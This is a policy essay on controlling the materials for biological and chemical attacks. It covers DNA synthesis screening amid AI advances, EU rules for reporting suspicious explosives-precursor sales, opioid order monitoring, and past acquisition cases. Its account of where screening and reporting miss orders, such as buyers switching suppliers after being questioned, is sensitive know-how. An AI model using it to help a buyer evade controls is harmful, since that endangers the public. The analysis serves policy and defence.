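A person needs knowledge, materials and practical skill to misuse biology. Knowledge was long a barrier because acquiring it took years of training among colleagues who might notice if something was wrong. AI models can now give expert answers to anyone who asks. Christine Wormuth, NTI's president, writes that they outperform many PhD virologists on questions about highly technical laboratory skills. Model developers try to block dangerous requests, but governments cannot easily restrict knowledge once it is widely available. They can still restrict materials, and those controls will have to stop more people if lack of knowledge stops fewer.

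Synthetic DNA stands out among these materials because synthesis is the stage where a digital design becomes physical, as RAND says in the European study. A design made with a model's help must still go through a supplier or a machine, and either can block it.

The argument is sound as far as it goes, but its strength depends partly on how far good answers translate into successful laboratory work, which is disputed. A virology test measures how well a model answers questions, and someone following its advice still has to carry out the experiments. That obstacle becomes less reassuring as models get better at finding and correcting a novice's mistakes. A check that costs a small fraction of an order's price is justified even if the dispute remains unresolved.

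The other question is whether AI also weakens screening. Mehta and Hopkins warn that design tools could quickly make screening against fixed lists obsolete. The day after the White House issued its policy, Monrad and colleagues, whose organisation funds much of the work on DNA screening, wrote that many current screening protocols may be inadequate without further updates. Their organisation is paying for better algorithms, and they remain optimistic. But they accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority. This concession from a major funder supports putting technical details in rules that NIST can update rather than in a statute.

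These concerns led a group of scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials to publish an open letter on 3 June 2026 that asked for mandatory screening and record-keeping, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with Nobel laureates, national security figures from both parties and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA, according to a statement of the same title (2026) by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter. The letter's own site, which has the same title, also lists Esvelt, Wormuth and Gerald Parker, a former head of biosecurity at the White House National Security Council.

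The letter is good evidence that the proposal has broad support, including from firms that would have to comply, but weaker evidence that screening works. Some signatories also have an interest in the outcome, though that does not make them wrong. DNA manufacturers that already screen would benefit if their competitors had to screen too, and AI companies may prefer a control at the point of sale to tighter limits on their models. The White House policy issued five months later included verified screening and long-term records, but the letter had asked for legislation, which Congress has not passed.

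### One safeguard among several

Some specialists who support screening think the debate puts too much weight on it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins calls screening necessary but only one measure among many. She worries that the US policy concentrates on synthetic DNA and does not close off other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She would spend more on vaccines, hospital preparedness and other defences, which would help against a natural pandemic as much as a deliberate one.

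The strongest practical reason for not relying on screening alone is that it helps only against someone who places an order, whereas a hospital that can handle a surge of patients helps whatever caused the outbreak, including an accident or a state program that never uses a commercial supplier. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) divides its recommendations for US policy in a similar way. It covers synthesis screening and laboratory regulation together in one section of its chapter on prevention, and has further chapters on detection, attribution, response and resilience.

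Practical skill is another safeguard, though no government designed it. Epstein and colleagues note that, when critics seized on a journalist's purchase of a smallpox fragment in 2006, some biosecurity experts replied that ordering DNA is only the first step in a complicated process. The buyer still needs a suitable laboratory, experience and a good deal of persistence. Not every missed order is therefore a near-catastrophe, but screening still matters because better AI advice and laboratory automation could reduce the skill required, and a government would have little warning of how much.

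Zakaria and colleagues use the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, which compares each safeguard to a slice with holes in it. Several slices together let less through than any one of them, as long as the holes do not line up. But the holes could line up if the same advances in AI weaken both the screening software and the barrier of skill. The two safeguards could then fail together, and multiplying their separate success rates would overstate the protection they provide.

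Monrad and colleagues' organisation is broadening its funding with a second program for other parts of the biological supply chain, including contract research companies, automated laboratories, and suppliers of live pathogens. Monrad and colleagues also want better ways to report signs of misuse to law enforcement, and they regard such reporting as an increasingly crucial complement to refusing orders.

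## How suspicious orders are reported and followed up

A supplier that refuses a suspicious order without reporting it protects only its own stock. A report is meant to alert someone who can investigate the buyer. The European Union's law on explosives precursors has some of the most detailed public rules on these reports, and Dutch researchers have tracked the reports through most of the steps between filing and outcome.

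### The duty under Article 9

Under the European Union regulation of 2019, a transaction is suspicious if the seller has reasonable grounds, after considering all relevant factors, to suspect that a regulated precursor is intended for making illegal explosives. Sellers must report suspicious purchases, whether attempted or completed, by any customer, including a business whose identity they have already verified.

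Article 9 mentions a few broad warning signs, such as an explanation that makes little sense, an order that does not fit ordinary use, or reluctance to prove identity. None of these is conclusive. The European Commission's *Guidelines for the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2020) tell sellers to judge each case separately and to avoid applying the signs in a discriminatory way. The Commission publishes only part of its advice on recognising these purchases and shares the rest with an expert committee of officials and trade associations. A complete public list would help illicit buyers avoid suspicion, but withholding it leaves a small shop outside any association with less guidance than a large chain.

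The seller may refuse a suspicious sale but does not have to, and the guidelines say that refusing should not put shop staff at risk. Either way, the seller must report the transaction within 24 hours of concluding that it is suspicious, so a head office that identifies a suspicious sale in last week's records still has a day to report it. A seller that never examined its sales would never reach that conclusion, so Article 9 separately requires sellers and online marketplaces to have reasonable procedures for detecting suspicious transactions.

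The report goes to the national contact point of the country where the purchase took place or was attempted. It must give the reasons for suspicion and, if possible, the customer's identity. The guidelines suggest adding details of the transaction and any camera footage. They also recommend that governments protect the person who made the report, for example by not revealing details to their workplace unnecessarily.

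Thefts and disappearances must also be reported within 24 hours of discovery, but the duty covers more people. Farms and factories that use regulated precursors and private individuals who hold restricted ones under a licence must all report significant losses. Whether a loss is "significant" depends on whether the amount is unusual in the circumstances, so ordinary shoplifting may not count. These reports are needed because no seller has checked whoever now holds the stolen goods.

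Contact points must be available day and night, but each country chooses which body serves as its contact point. In the European Commission's November 2025 list, Germany has 16 contact points, one in each state's criminal police office. The list names the State Security Service for Latvia, an intelligence centre for terrorism and organised crime for Spain, and a precursor unit within the drug-crime section of the criminal police for Austria. The choice probably affects how a report is followed up, since a drugs unit and a security service hold different files and look for different things.

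### A report's path in the Netherlands

The best public account of what happens to a report is Kruize and Gruter (2021), *Evaluatie van de Wet precursoren voor explosieven*, a study for the Dutch justice ministry's research centre. It covers the years when the EU's earlier regulation applied, which had a similar reporting duty.

At one chain of home-improvement stores, a report usually starts when a cashier mentions an odd purchase to the store manager. The manager calls head office, which decides whether the matter is relevant and has the store fill in a form. By then the customer has normally left with the goods. Sellers have agreed with the police and the national counter-terrorism coordinator that, in principle, they complete a suspicious sale and report it afterwards. This spares staff a confrontation and gives the police a buyer to trace, but the police have to act quickly. Kruize and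 Gruter did not learn how often officers later visited such buyers, though they heard of occasional cases.

Emailed reports go to a desk run by the tax authority's investigation service, which has taken reports on drug precursors since 1995. The government wanted businesses to have a single place to report, so this desk also receives reports about explosives precursors and forwards them to a specialist unit of the national police. Telephone calls go straight to the police because the desk is not open around the clock.

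Sorting the emails is difficult because some chemicals can be misused for either purpose. In 2017 the police discovered that tax desk staff had not known they were supposed to forward one category of report. Some sellers report to a local police officer instead, and not all of those reports reach the national unit.

The police unit decides whether the report concerns explosives and whether it looks serious. Officers may ask the shop for camera footage. They can check the buyer against earlier reports and police records, and if the buyer lives abroad, they pass the report to that country. Lost and misdirected reports do the most harm at this stage, because two weak reports about the same person may look serious only when the same office has both.

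From 2017 to 2020 the unit registered 413 reports, six about a theft or loss and the rest about suspicious transactions. Officers considered most of them harmless and passed 90, or 22 percent, to regional police for further investigation. The national unit does not track what the regional forces find, so Kruize and Gruter could not say whether the reports had led the police to any criminals or prevented any crimes. The 22 percent may overstate the share of real threats, since regional police could have cleared most of the 90, but nobody knows whether any of the 323 closed reports deserved more attention.

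Online platforms made 42 percent of the reports, shops 39 percent and wholesalers 8 percent. About half of the customers whose identity the police knew were businesses, which suggests that suppliers stay alert even after a buyer shows a company number.

Nearly half of the reports concerned substances on neither of the regulation's lists, which suppliers had no legal duty to report. Some of these reports were probably mistakes, but police staff told the researchers that reports about one unlisted poison may have prevented suicides.

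### Reporting in Britain and to the FBI

Britain's system closely resembles the European one. *The Control of Explosives Precursors and Poisons Regulations 2023* set a 24-hour limit for reporting suspicious transactions, disappearances and thefts. ProtectUK, the police's counter-terrorism advice service, says that the 24 hours for reporting a loss start when someone becomes aware of it, and that businesses that use the chemicals must also report. According to the official guidance *Supplying explosives precursors and poisons*, the duty covers poisons as well as explosives precursors. Suppliers can report through a digital service, so they don't have to work out which police force to call.

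The British Retail Consortium, the retailers' trade association, had objected to the deadline in its *Response to Amendments to the Poisons Act 1972*. It said that several employees often have to help prepare a report, and that a suspicion raised on a Friday evening could not be reported before Monday. Meeting the limit would mean paying staff to cover weekends. The objection is reasonable, but so is the Commission's reason for its own limit, that an attack may follow soon after a purchase. Letting shops send a short first notice and the details later would largely address both concerns.

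The rules for American DNA suppliers are much looser. Under the US health department's guidance, they should report suspicious orders to the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. The coordinator can consult specialists at headquarters, have agents talk to the customer, or close the matter. No federal law provides a general definition of a suspicious DNA order or sets a deadline for reporting one, but the November 2026 policy will make reporting a condition of selling to federally funded researchers.

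An informal channel lets a supplier ring a coordinator it knows for advice before deciding whether an order is suspicious. But much depends on whether the supplier thinks to call, and the companies Kane and Parker interviewed had rarely called.

### What the counts can show

Few governments publish how many reports they receive. The evaluation of the earlier regulation in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2018) lists suspicious transactions among the subjects on which accurate statistics were rarely available. It gives a figure for one country, described only as European with a population of five million. More recently, in Kuik and Yeşilgöz-Zegerius's *Vragen van het lid Kuik (CDA)* (2022), the Dutch justice minister told a member of parliament that the country's reporting desk had received 68 reports so far that year.

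| Place | Period | Published count |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2017–2020 | 413, including six thefts or losses |
| Netherlands | 2022, up to the minister's answer in early November | 68 |
| Unnamed European country with 5 million people | September 2014 to about early 2018 | Close to 150, including thefts and disappearances |
| European Union as a whole | Any year | None on the Commission's public page |
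| Great Britain | Any year | No regular series apparent |
| United States, DNA suppliers' reports to the FBI | Any year | No regular series apparent |

Some of the data are not public. In 2020 the Commission adopted a programme for monitoring the current regulation, and the Dutch government says it now has to report to the EU on the regulation every year.

The two European countries had similar reporting rates, with roughly six reports per million people a year in the Netherlands and eight or nine in the unnamed country. The similarity may be a coincidence, since most reports in the unnamed country came from national authorities and the police, while those in the Netherlands came mainly from sellers. The Commission found that reporting varied significantly across Europe, and the same is true of reports on drug precursors.

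Even the Dutch total of about 100 reports a year is uncertain. Some companies told Kruize and Gruter that they made dozens of reports a year, and others said hundreds. Most of these reports may have concerned drug precursors, which the police unit does not count. Kruize and Gruter also doubted that the tax desk forwarded everything it should have.

Reports of suspicious orders can increase even when the danger has not. The European Commission said that member states had seen more reports under the first regulation, and attributed this partly to greater awareness among the businesses handling the chemicals. When a retail chain trains its cashiers, they notice purchases they would have ignored a month earlier, even though the customers have not changed. Reports can also increase after a publicity campaign, when the list of chemicals gets longer, or when a large online platform starts searching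 its orders.

Falls in reports are just as hard to interpret. Dutch reports about the chemicals on the stricter list dropped considerably in 2019 and 2020. By then, many retailers had stopped selling the strongest products, so there were fewer sales that could raise suspicion, and the pandemic disrupted trade in 2020. The 2022 figure also looks low compared with the earlier average of about 100 a year, even though the law explicitly required online marketplaces to report by then. Possible reasons include fewer suspicious buyers, tired staff and another change in how the desks sort their emails.

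Publishing the number of reports that police investigate alongside the total would help show whether a rise in reports reflects a growing threat. Suppose a country receives 100 reports one year and 200 the next, and its police refer 22 and then 24 of them for investigation. Most of the rise would more likely be due to better training than to a doubling of the threat. If referrals also doubled, the case for a growing threat would be stronger, though the police might just have hired more investigators. The only way to be sure is to record what the investigations found, which the Dutch national unit did not do.

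### What sellers stand to lose

Most of the burden of reporting falls on the seller, who receives little of the benefit. Sellers' most immediate fear is offending an innocent customer. A spokesperson for a Dutch home-improvement chain said the company did not want arguments at the till, because buying a lot of something is legal. Rules that let a seller complete the sale and report it without telling the customer reduce this worry. It is harder for a DNA supplier to be discreet, because it normally holds a flagged order and questions the customer, who then knows something is wrong.

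Reporting also takes time, about one working day a month according to companies that responded to the European Commission's consultation. A supporting study put the total cost to businesses at between €96 million and €368 million a year, with a best estimate of €232 million. That estimate is hard to believe, because if businesses throughout the EU had reported at the Dutch rate, they would have made about 3,000 reports a year, at more than €75,000 each. Only 24 of the 273 businesses invited to the survey replied, and the study probably applied the experience of a few active companies to many that seldom report anything. The true burden is likely to be much smaller, although it falls more heavily on companies that take the duty seriously.

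Liability can discourage reporting or encourage too much of it. A seller who reports a completed sale is admitting that it supplied a buyer it distrusted. Some Dutch sellers said that in the early years the person taking the report asked why they had completed the sale, which made them feel accused. One chemical dealer said that someone making a report could quickly end up as the accused. The question was unfair as well as discouraging, because the authorities had agreed that sellers should normally complete these sales.

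Penalties for failing to report encourage companies to report more, at least where they expect inspectors to enforce them. The regulation requires member states to set effective penalties but lets them decide the details. It exempts online marketplaces from liability if they have reasonable detection procedures. This is a sensible compromise, because a company that would be punished for every missed case has good reason to report almost everything.

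### The comparison with banks

Banking is an example of such over-reporting. Most countries require banks to report transactions that may involve money laundering or terrorist financing, and regulators have imposed very large fines on banks that failed to report them. American financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

Authorities follow up only a small share of reports about suspicious financial transactions. Europol, the EU's police agency, estimated in 2017 that investigators in the EU pursued about 10 percent of these reports, a share that had barely changed since 2006. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that law enforcement had followed up a median of 4 percent of their reports. The banks wanted lighter rules and had an interest in a low number, and the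 survey missed reports that investigators used without contacting the bank. Investigators also search old reports when they open new cases, so a report that nobody acts on at first can still help years later.

The economist Előd Takáts explained the problem in a 2011 paper on "crying wolf". A bank knows more than the government about which transactions look suspicious, and its reports are useful because they pass on that judgement. If the fine for missing a case is high enough, the bank stops judging and reports anything that might later embarrass it. The government then gets more reports but learns less from them, because it can't tell which transactions the bank really suspected. Takáts suggested lower fines, and even a fee for each report, to make banks selective again.

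Dutch police passed on 22 percent of the chemical reports to regional forces, but a referral is not the same as a follow-up by an investigator, so comparing this figure with the one for bank reports does not show which system works better. The difference in volume is more informative. A handful of officers can read a hundred chemical reports a year with a care that would be impossible for millions of bank reports.

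Defensive over-reporting also seems unlikely to be the main problem for explosives precursors at present. The Dutch inspectorate had hardly ever used its power to check companies' records, and Kruize and Gruter concluded that businesses had little to fear from it. Some sellers were reluctant to report at all. One dealer refused a customer whose story he did not believe but told nobody, because he felt he had no hard evidence and had not made the sale. Reporting whenever in doubt would improve a system like this one, though it would make reporting by banks worse.

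Reporting of synthetic DNA orders could come to resemble reporting by banks once screening software starts sending flagged orders to federal authorities under the new American policy. If the software forwards every match automatically, the FBI will receive many reports with no human judgement about the buyer. It would learn more from fewer reports in which a reviewer explains what the customer was asked and why the answer was unsatisfactory.

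Banking law also offers protections that Article 9 lacks. American law protects banks from civil claims over the reports they file and forbids them to tell customers about those reports. EU money-laundering rules require governments to give banks timely feedback on their reports where practicable. For explosives precursors, the European Commission only encourages companies and authorities to set up a "feedback loop".

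The lack of feedback was the most common complaint about the Dutch reporting desks. Sellers received a formal acknowledgement and then usually heard nothing. Some said this weakened their motivation to keep reporting, and people who trained shop staff said they needed examples to persuade employees that reports mattered. A few reports have stopped attacks and would be the best examples, but the shops that filed them may never find out.

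Police often have good reasons not to discuss an open investigation, but they can give useful feedback without identifying anyone. One retailer suggested an occasional newsletter about cases that reports had helped to solve. In June 2020 the police unit invited representatives of drugstore chains to visit and told them about past cases without revealing sensitive details. The visitors valued the meeting and left convinced that their work had a purpose.

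In a letter to parliament, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2021), the minister responsible at the time promised to explore with the police how to tell businesses more about what happens to reports. He expected this to increase the number of reports and improve their quality. This is plausible, but feedback that only praises companies for reporting could produce more reports without making them better. Companies also need to hear which reports were no use, and the police can tell them only if they track how their inquiries end.

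## How purchase monitoring could find unusual patterns

In purchase monitoring, a supplier, a regulator or an independent body searches many orders at once, including those that no seller found suspicious. The best-documented example is in the United States, where wholesalers must monitor pharmacies' orders for opioid painkillers, and courts and auditors have examined how well the system worked.

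### Three ways to decide what is unusual

Purchase monitoring needs a definition of "normal". GAO's *Drug Control* (2020), an audit of how the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used opioid sales data, describes three kinds of analysis that differ mainly in where that definition comes from.

With *fixed rules*, a person decides in advance what counts as unusual, and software flags every order that fits. This takes expert knowledge of the trade but little data, and it is easy to explain to a customer or a court why an order was flagged. But one rule treats very different customers alike, so a rule that suits a small clinic may flag a large hospital every week. Rules also go out of date, so a legitimate business that grows keeps triggering the same rule until somebody changes it.

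*Comparison with similar customers* means checking, for example, one pharmacy's orders against those of others in its area. This requires data on many customers and a sensible way to group them. A laboratory doing unique work will look abnormal even if it is innocent, because it has no real peers. If a whole group has a problem, a bad customer in it will look ordinary. Some monitors instead compare customers with their own past orders, but this doesn't work for new customers.

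*Machine-learned detection* uses software that infers patterns from past orders. One version learns from confirmed cases and scores new orders by their resemblance to them. It needs many cases, but so few attempts to buy materials for biological or chemical weapons are known that the software would mostly learn incidental details about a handful of people. The other version learns what ordinary orders look like and flags whatever departs from them. It needs a long history of orders but no examples of wrongdoing, and it would flag many legitimate orders because research often involves unusual purchases. Either version may flag an order without giving a reason that a reviewer could put to the customer.

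### Why nearly every flag is innocent

Because malicious orders are rare, there is a limit to how strongly a flag from any monitoring method can indicate that an order is malicious. The following numbers are invented to show the arithmetic.

Suppose suppliers receive 1,000,000 orders, of which 5 are malicious. A monitor catches 4 of the 5 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the innocent orders. That 1 percent is about 10,000 orders, so only about 1 in 2,500 flagged orders is malicious.

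The general formula is:

share of flags that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Here *s* is the detection rate (0.8), *p* is the base rate, or the share of all orders that are malicious (0.000005), and *f* is the false-positive rate, or the share of innocent orders that the monitor flags (0.01). The numerator represents flags on malicious orders, and the denominator represents all flags.

When *p* is this small, the share of flags that are real is very close to *sp*/*f*, so halving the false-positive rate almost doubles that share. Catching all 5 malicious orders would help much less, raising it only to about 1 in 2,000. Catching the fifth order matters a great deal for safety, but it would hardly change a reviewer's workload.

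A second review of the flagged orders helps far more. If it clears 99 percent of the false alarms and keeps all 4 real cases, about 100 false alarms remain, and about 1 in 26 of the remaining flags is real.

| Invented case, per 1,000,000 orders | Real flags | Innocent flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass, 5 malicious orders | 4 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 2,500 |
| After a review that clears 99% of innocent flags | 4 | About 100 | About 1 in 26 |
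| After a review that clears 90% of innocent flags | 4 | About 1,000 | About 1 in 250 |
| First pass, 50,000 malicious orders | 40,000 | 9,500 | About 4 in 5 |

The 1-in-26 result generously assumes that the reviewer has new information, such as the customer's explanation, and stays alert through some 2,500 innocent cases for every real one. Without new information, a second look at the same data would probably repeat the first mistake. If the reviewer missed 2 of the 4 real cases, about 1 in 51 of the remaining flags would be real, and the whole system would have caught only 2 of the 5 malicious orders.

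A rate of 1 in 26 easily justifies telephoning each customer, but it would be a poor basis for permanently refusing their orders, because the other 25 would be refused too.

Because malicious orders are rare, it is also hard to tell whether a monitor works. At the invented base rate, a supplier with 1,000 orders a month would receive one malicious order about every 17 years. If its monitor never catches one, that could be because the monitor is broken or because no malicious order has arrived.

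### What the law asked of opioid wholesalers

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 requires every company that makes or distributes opioids to register with DEA, run a system to identify suspicious orders, and report those orders to the agency. Under the law, these include orders of unusual size or frequency and orders that depart substantially from a normal pattern. DEA leaves each company to decide how its system will apply these criteria.

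In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration* (Pillard, 2017), a federal appeals court in Washington settled what a wholesaler must do when its software flags an order. In 2009 Masters had paid $500,000 to settle DEA accusations that it failed to report suspicious orders from internet pharmacies, and it promised a better system. It wrote software that held orders that departed from a customer's usual pattern, and a protocol for staff to investigate each one. DEA later found that on hundreds of occasions the company had neither reported a held order nor carried out the required investigation, and it revoked the company's registration.

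Masters argued that its software was designed to hold many harmless orders, so an order became suspicious only when an employee had investigated it and decided it was. An administrative judge had largely agreed, reasoning that the company had to report only orders it thought likely to reach the illegal market. DEA's head rejected that standard because suspicion requires much less evidence than likelihood. The court upheld the agency's decision, ruling that a held order was suspicious unless staff dispelled the suspicion. It also noted that Masters had routinely failed to do the investigations its argument relied on.

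The wholesaler must therefore report a suspicious order, and then either refuse it or investigate and ship only if the drugs are unlikely to be diverted. Pillard called the reporting duty "relatively modest", since a company only has to pass on basic information that DEA can combine with reports from elsewhere in the supply chain.

The ruling makes sense for opioids, but it would be a heavy burden where malicious orders are very rare. In the invented example, suppliers would have to investigate or report about 10,000 orders to deal with 4 malicious ones. A company would be tempted to make its monitor less sensitive, or to report every flagged order without investigating it.

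Courts are still working out how much more the duty requires. In 2022 a trial judge in West Virginia found that the three largest wholesalers had met it. A federal appeals court reversed that finding in October 2025, according to Carrier Management (2025), an insurance trade publication. The appeals court sent the case back without holding the companies liable, but JURIST's *Federal appeals court resurrects West Virginia opioid lawsuit* (2025) reports that they could face a $2.5 billion plan to repair the damage. According to Regulatory Oversight (2025), a law firm's publication, the trial court must now consider individual orders, and any increases the wholesalers made to the monthly limits they had set for pharmacies are relevant. If the trial court takes that view, a company will have to defend changes to its monitoring rules as well as the rules themselves.

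### What happened to the reports

In its *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019), which dealt with opioids, the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that DEA's central database of suspicious orders held reports from only 8 of about 1,400 companies required to report. The rest sent their reports to DEA's field offices, and the agency could not find them when the inspectors asked for them.

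A few months later, GAO counted at least 1.5 million reports in DEA's electronic systems since 2014. Together, the two audits suggest that a small number of companies produced most of them.

More than a million reports were filed, but DEA rarely used them to find new cases. GAO interviewed eight field offices, which were not a representative sample. Two said that reports had been the main reason for opening criminal investigations in the past year, at most four between them. A third recalled two convictions in cases that began with a report. The reports still had some value, since six of the eight offices consulted them during routine inspections.

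Officials blamed the quality of the reports. Some companies reported every order above a fixed threshold, and many gave no reason for their suspicion. Each company also used its own method, so their reports were hard to compare. One office described one company's reports as "spot on" because the company had visited the customer and set out what it found.

DEA's own record-keeping was at least as much to blame. Some field offices kept reports on paper in accordion folders, so they couldn't be searched electronically. The agency also received details of more than 72 million drug transactions a year from about 1,250 companies, but officials could name only one analysis of them that used a computer algorithm, a quarterly comparison of an area's purchases with its population. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) write in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* that logs used to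 monitor AI systems are only as useful as the processes that examine them, and the same was true of DEA's records.

In October 2019, DEA opened a new central database in which companies must give a reason for each report, although at first they could choose to report in other ways. The web page for GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) lists all four of the audit's recommendations as implemented. It also describes an analysis platform from February 2021 that helps staff spot outliers and regional trends in drug sales, but it does not give the number of cases the new tools have uncovered.

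### Why opioids were the easier problem

The biggest difference is in the last row of the table. If 5 percent of orders were malicious, the same monitor would be right about four times in five without any second review. Nobody knows the true figure for opioid orders, but diversion was plainly common. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General cites surveys in which 4.8 million Americans admitted abusing prescription drugs in 2001. This is a count of people, not orders, and many will have got their pills from a friend or a doctor, but they made up a large market that needed a steady supply. In the Masters case alone, the DEA alleged that one mid-chain company had supplied eight illegitimate pharmacies.

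Those pharmacies also bought repeatedly, so a monitor had time to notice. A pharmacists' association told GAO that stopping any single order would rarely have a significant effect on public health, and that "trends don't happen in a day". Most of the industry groups therefore saw little value in real-time monitoring. But someone who wants a dangerous pathogen may order only once, and a trend that appears after delivery is useful only to investigators.

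Opioid monitors also had better data. Every lawful seller and buyer was registered, one agency received the sales records, and pharmacies placed similar orders. No authority has a comparable record of sales of synthetic DNA or explosives precursors, and a laboratory's orders change with each project.

Monitoring is likely to work better for drug precursors than for pathogens or explosives precursors. Drug precursors are the closest match to opioids because their illegal buyers also order repeatedly.

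Even with these advantages, opioid monitoring may have made it harder for some people to get treatment for addiction. Under national settlements worth up to $21 billion, the three largest wholesalers agreed to set limits for each pharmacy based on data such as its ordering history and that of similar customers nearby. The wholesaler McKesson says on its web page *Controlled Substance Monitoring Program (CSMP)* that its algorithms block and report orders that reach a threshold. Some pharmacies have reportedly become hesitant to order buprenorphine, a medicine that treats opioid addiction, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Opioid Litigation* (2025).

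The administrative lessons transfer more easily than the statistical ones. Reports need to say why an order seemed suspicious, be stored in one searchable place, and go to someone with time to read them. These points matter even more in a system that looks for rare events, since it may receive only one useful report in a decade.

### Pooling data between suppliers

Buyers often use several suppliers for ordinary reasons, such as price or protection against shortages, so each supplier sees only part of what a customer buys. An unusual pattern may be visible only in the customer's combined purchases. Governments and companies have tried to solve this problem for opioids in two ways.

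DEA introduced a lookup tool in 2018 and expanded it in 2019. A wholesaler can enter a customer's name and see how many suppliers that customer used in the past six months and how much of certain drugs it bought in total. Early users told GAO that they could search for only one pharmacy at a time, although some supplied thousands. By May 2021 DEA had dealt with all the limitations GAO identified.

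The second is a data clearinghouse, which the settlements require the three wholesalers to maintain until about April 2032. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) called for a contractor to collect the wholesalers' sales records daily or almost daily, give state regulators access, and show each wholesaler a customer's total purchases without identifying the other suppliers. In a later phase, after a pilot in one region, the clearinghouse might evaluate orders itself and tell wholesalers which to hold or block. The panel planned to open the first phase in November 2023 and the later phase by November 2025. It is unclear whether either opened on time, and McKesson's undated page still says that the clearinghouse "will be used" to collect data.

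Pooling information among synthetic DNA suppliers is still only a proposal. Chan and colleagues suggest that suppliers share logs or other information to recognise repeated suspicious activity that no single supplier would see, but do not report testing the idea.

*Privacy.* A laboratory's DNA orders can reveal what it is working on long before it publishes, and prescription records reveal patients' illnesses. The clearinghouse plan protects this information mainly through rules. It requires the contractor to mask patients' identities, bans the sale of the data, and normally gives the companies at least ten days' notice before the contractor releases confidential information to an outsider.

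For DNA, Chan and colleagues point to a technical answer in SecureDNA's system, which compares a customer's sequence with a database of hazards without revealing either one. This is a good answer to worries about checking single orders, but only a partial answer to worries about monitoring, which has to link one customer's orders over time and so needs a lasting record of who the customer is. Similar methods might be able to match customers across suppliers while hiding everything else. Until someone shows that this works at scale, the simplest protection is to pool only flagged orders and delete them after a fixed period, although this leaves patterns among unflagged orders hidden.

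Under competition law, competing companies are not normally supposed to tell each other who their customers are and how much they buy. DEA officials told GAO that wholesalers could use more detailed data for market research or to learn about a competitor's contracts with pharmacies. Showing only totals reduces this risk, but if a customer has just two suppliers, either can subtract its own sales from the total to learn how much the other sold.

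Sharing refusals between suppliers is a more serious problem. The clearinghouse plan includes data on pharmacies that a wholesaler has dropped or turned away over concerns about controlled drugs. These data are useful, but if every supplier acts on them automatically, one company's mistake can shut a customer out of the market. An agreement between competitors to refuse a customer can also break competition law. The usual remedy is to have an independent body hold the data and let each supplier decide alone. The later phase of the clearinghouse would instead let a central body block orders, which would be more consistent but would spread any error to all three wholesalers at once.

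Another solution is for the government to hold the pooled data, so that competitors never see it. The American policy of November 2026 moves toward this for synthetic DNA by having screening services send flagged orders from different suppliers to federal authorities. Having the government hold the data seems the most practical arrangement for now, but it may not make good use of them. The opioid audits showed that DEA had the only complete view of the market and for years did little with it.

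### AI as a reviewer

AI could help monitor purchases by searching for patterns across orders or by reviewing flags from a simpler monitor. Wholesalers and the DEA already use algorithms to search drug sales. No published trial appears to have tested AI on pooled orders for synthetic DNA or explosives precursors.

In a small trial by Acelas and colleagues, AI roughly matched human specialists in the reviewing role. At the costs measured there, a first check of the 10,000 flags in the invented example would cost about $140,000 with specialists and about $12,000 with the best model and a person to read its reports. A model can also draw on the literature about every pathogen, while an expert on one may know little about the next. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop at which a participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering tried to judge flagged sequences from several unrelated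 organisms and gained new respect for the people who do it for a living.

Accuracy is a bigger obstacle than cost. If the best model in that trial cleared false alarms at its overall accuracy of about 90 percent, about 1,000 would remain alongside the 4 real flags, so about 1 in 250 of the remaining flags would be real, rather than 1 in 26. Newer models would probably do better, but the trial measured decisions about individual customers, so it is weak evidence of how well AI would recognise a pattern across many orders.

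False positives may also fall repeatedly on the same people. Even with an overall false-positive rate of 1 percent, a monitor could flag every order from a scientist whose name resembles one on a watchlist. Names in non-Latin scripts make such mix-ups harder to resolve, and Carter and colleagues note that most countries have no sanctions list of their own for suppliers to consult. A model trained on past decisions may also reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them.

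Human reviewers have prejudices too, and theirs are harder to measure. A supplier can give a model the same file a thousand times, changing only the name or country, and count how often the answer changes. It could not do this with an employee. The supplier can also record flags by country and type of institution, and keep a list of customers' names it has already cleared. These tests help only if someone with the authority to overrule the model reads the results. Customers also need to be told about flags and have a way to respond, so that they can correct mistakes.

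## What known acquisition attempts show

Because malicious orders are so rare, public argument about these controls relies heavily on a few well-documented cases. In three of the best known, in Texas, Norway and Germany, someone was preparing an attack. The fourth involves an unlicensed laboratory in California. Prosecutors there have not accused anyone of planning an attack, but the case shows a good deal about what purchase controls can miss.

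### Two companies in Texas

On 1 February 2011, a chemical supplier told the FBI that Khalid Aldawsari, a Saudi student living in Lubbock, Texas, had ordered an explosives precursor. The freight company handling the delivery also became suspicious and returned the parcel. According to the Associated Press (2012), it contacted the local police and the FBI the same day, independently of the supplier.

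The supplier also asked Aldawsari what he wanted the chemical for. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi Student Sentenced to Life in Prison* (2012) describes him as frustrated by the questions. He cancelled the order and placed one with another company. The supplier's report to the FBI gave investigators a reason to look for him after he went elsewhere, which questions alone would not have done.

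Agents arrested him later that month and found a journal in which he wrote that he had been planning an attack for years. His lawyers argued that he had not built a bomb or chosen a target, but a jury convicted him in June 2012 of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. A judge later sentenced him to life in prison.

The US attorney, Sarah Saldaña, said that he "may well have gone undetected" without the private citizens who spoke up. The U.S. Department of Justice describes no earlier lead, which supports her view. The United States had no general reporting duty like the European one, so both companies seem to have acted voluntarily, as the supplier in the Harris case had in 1995.

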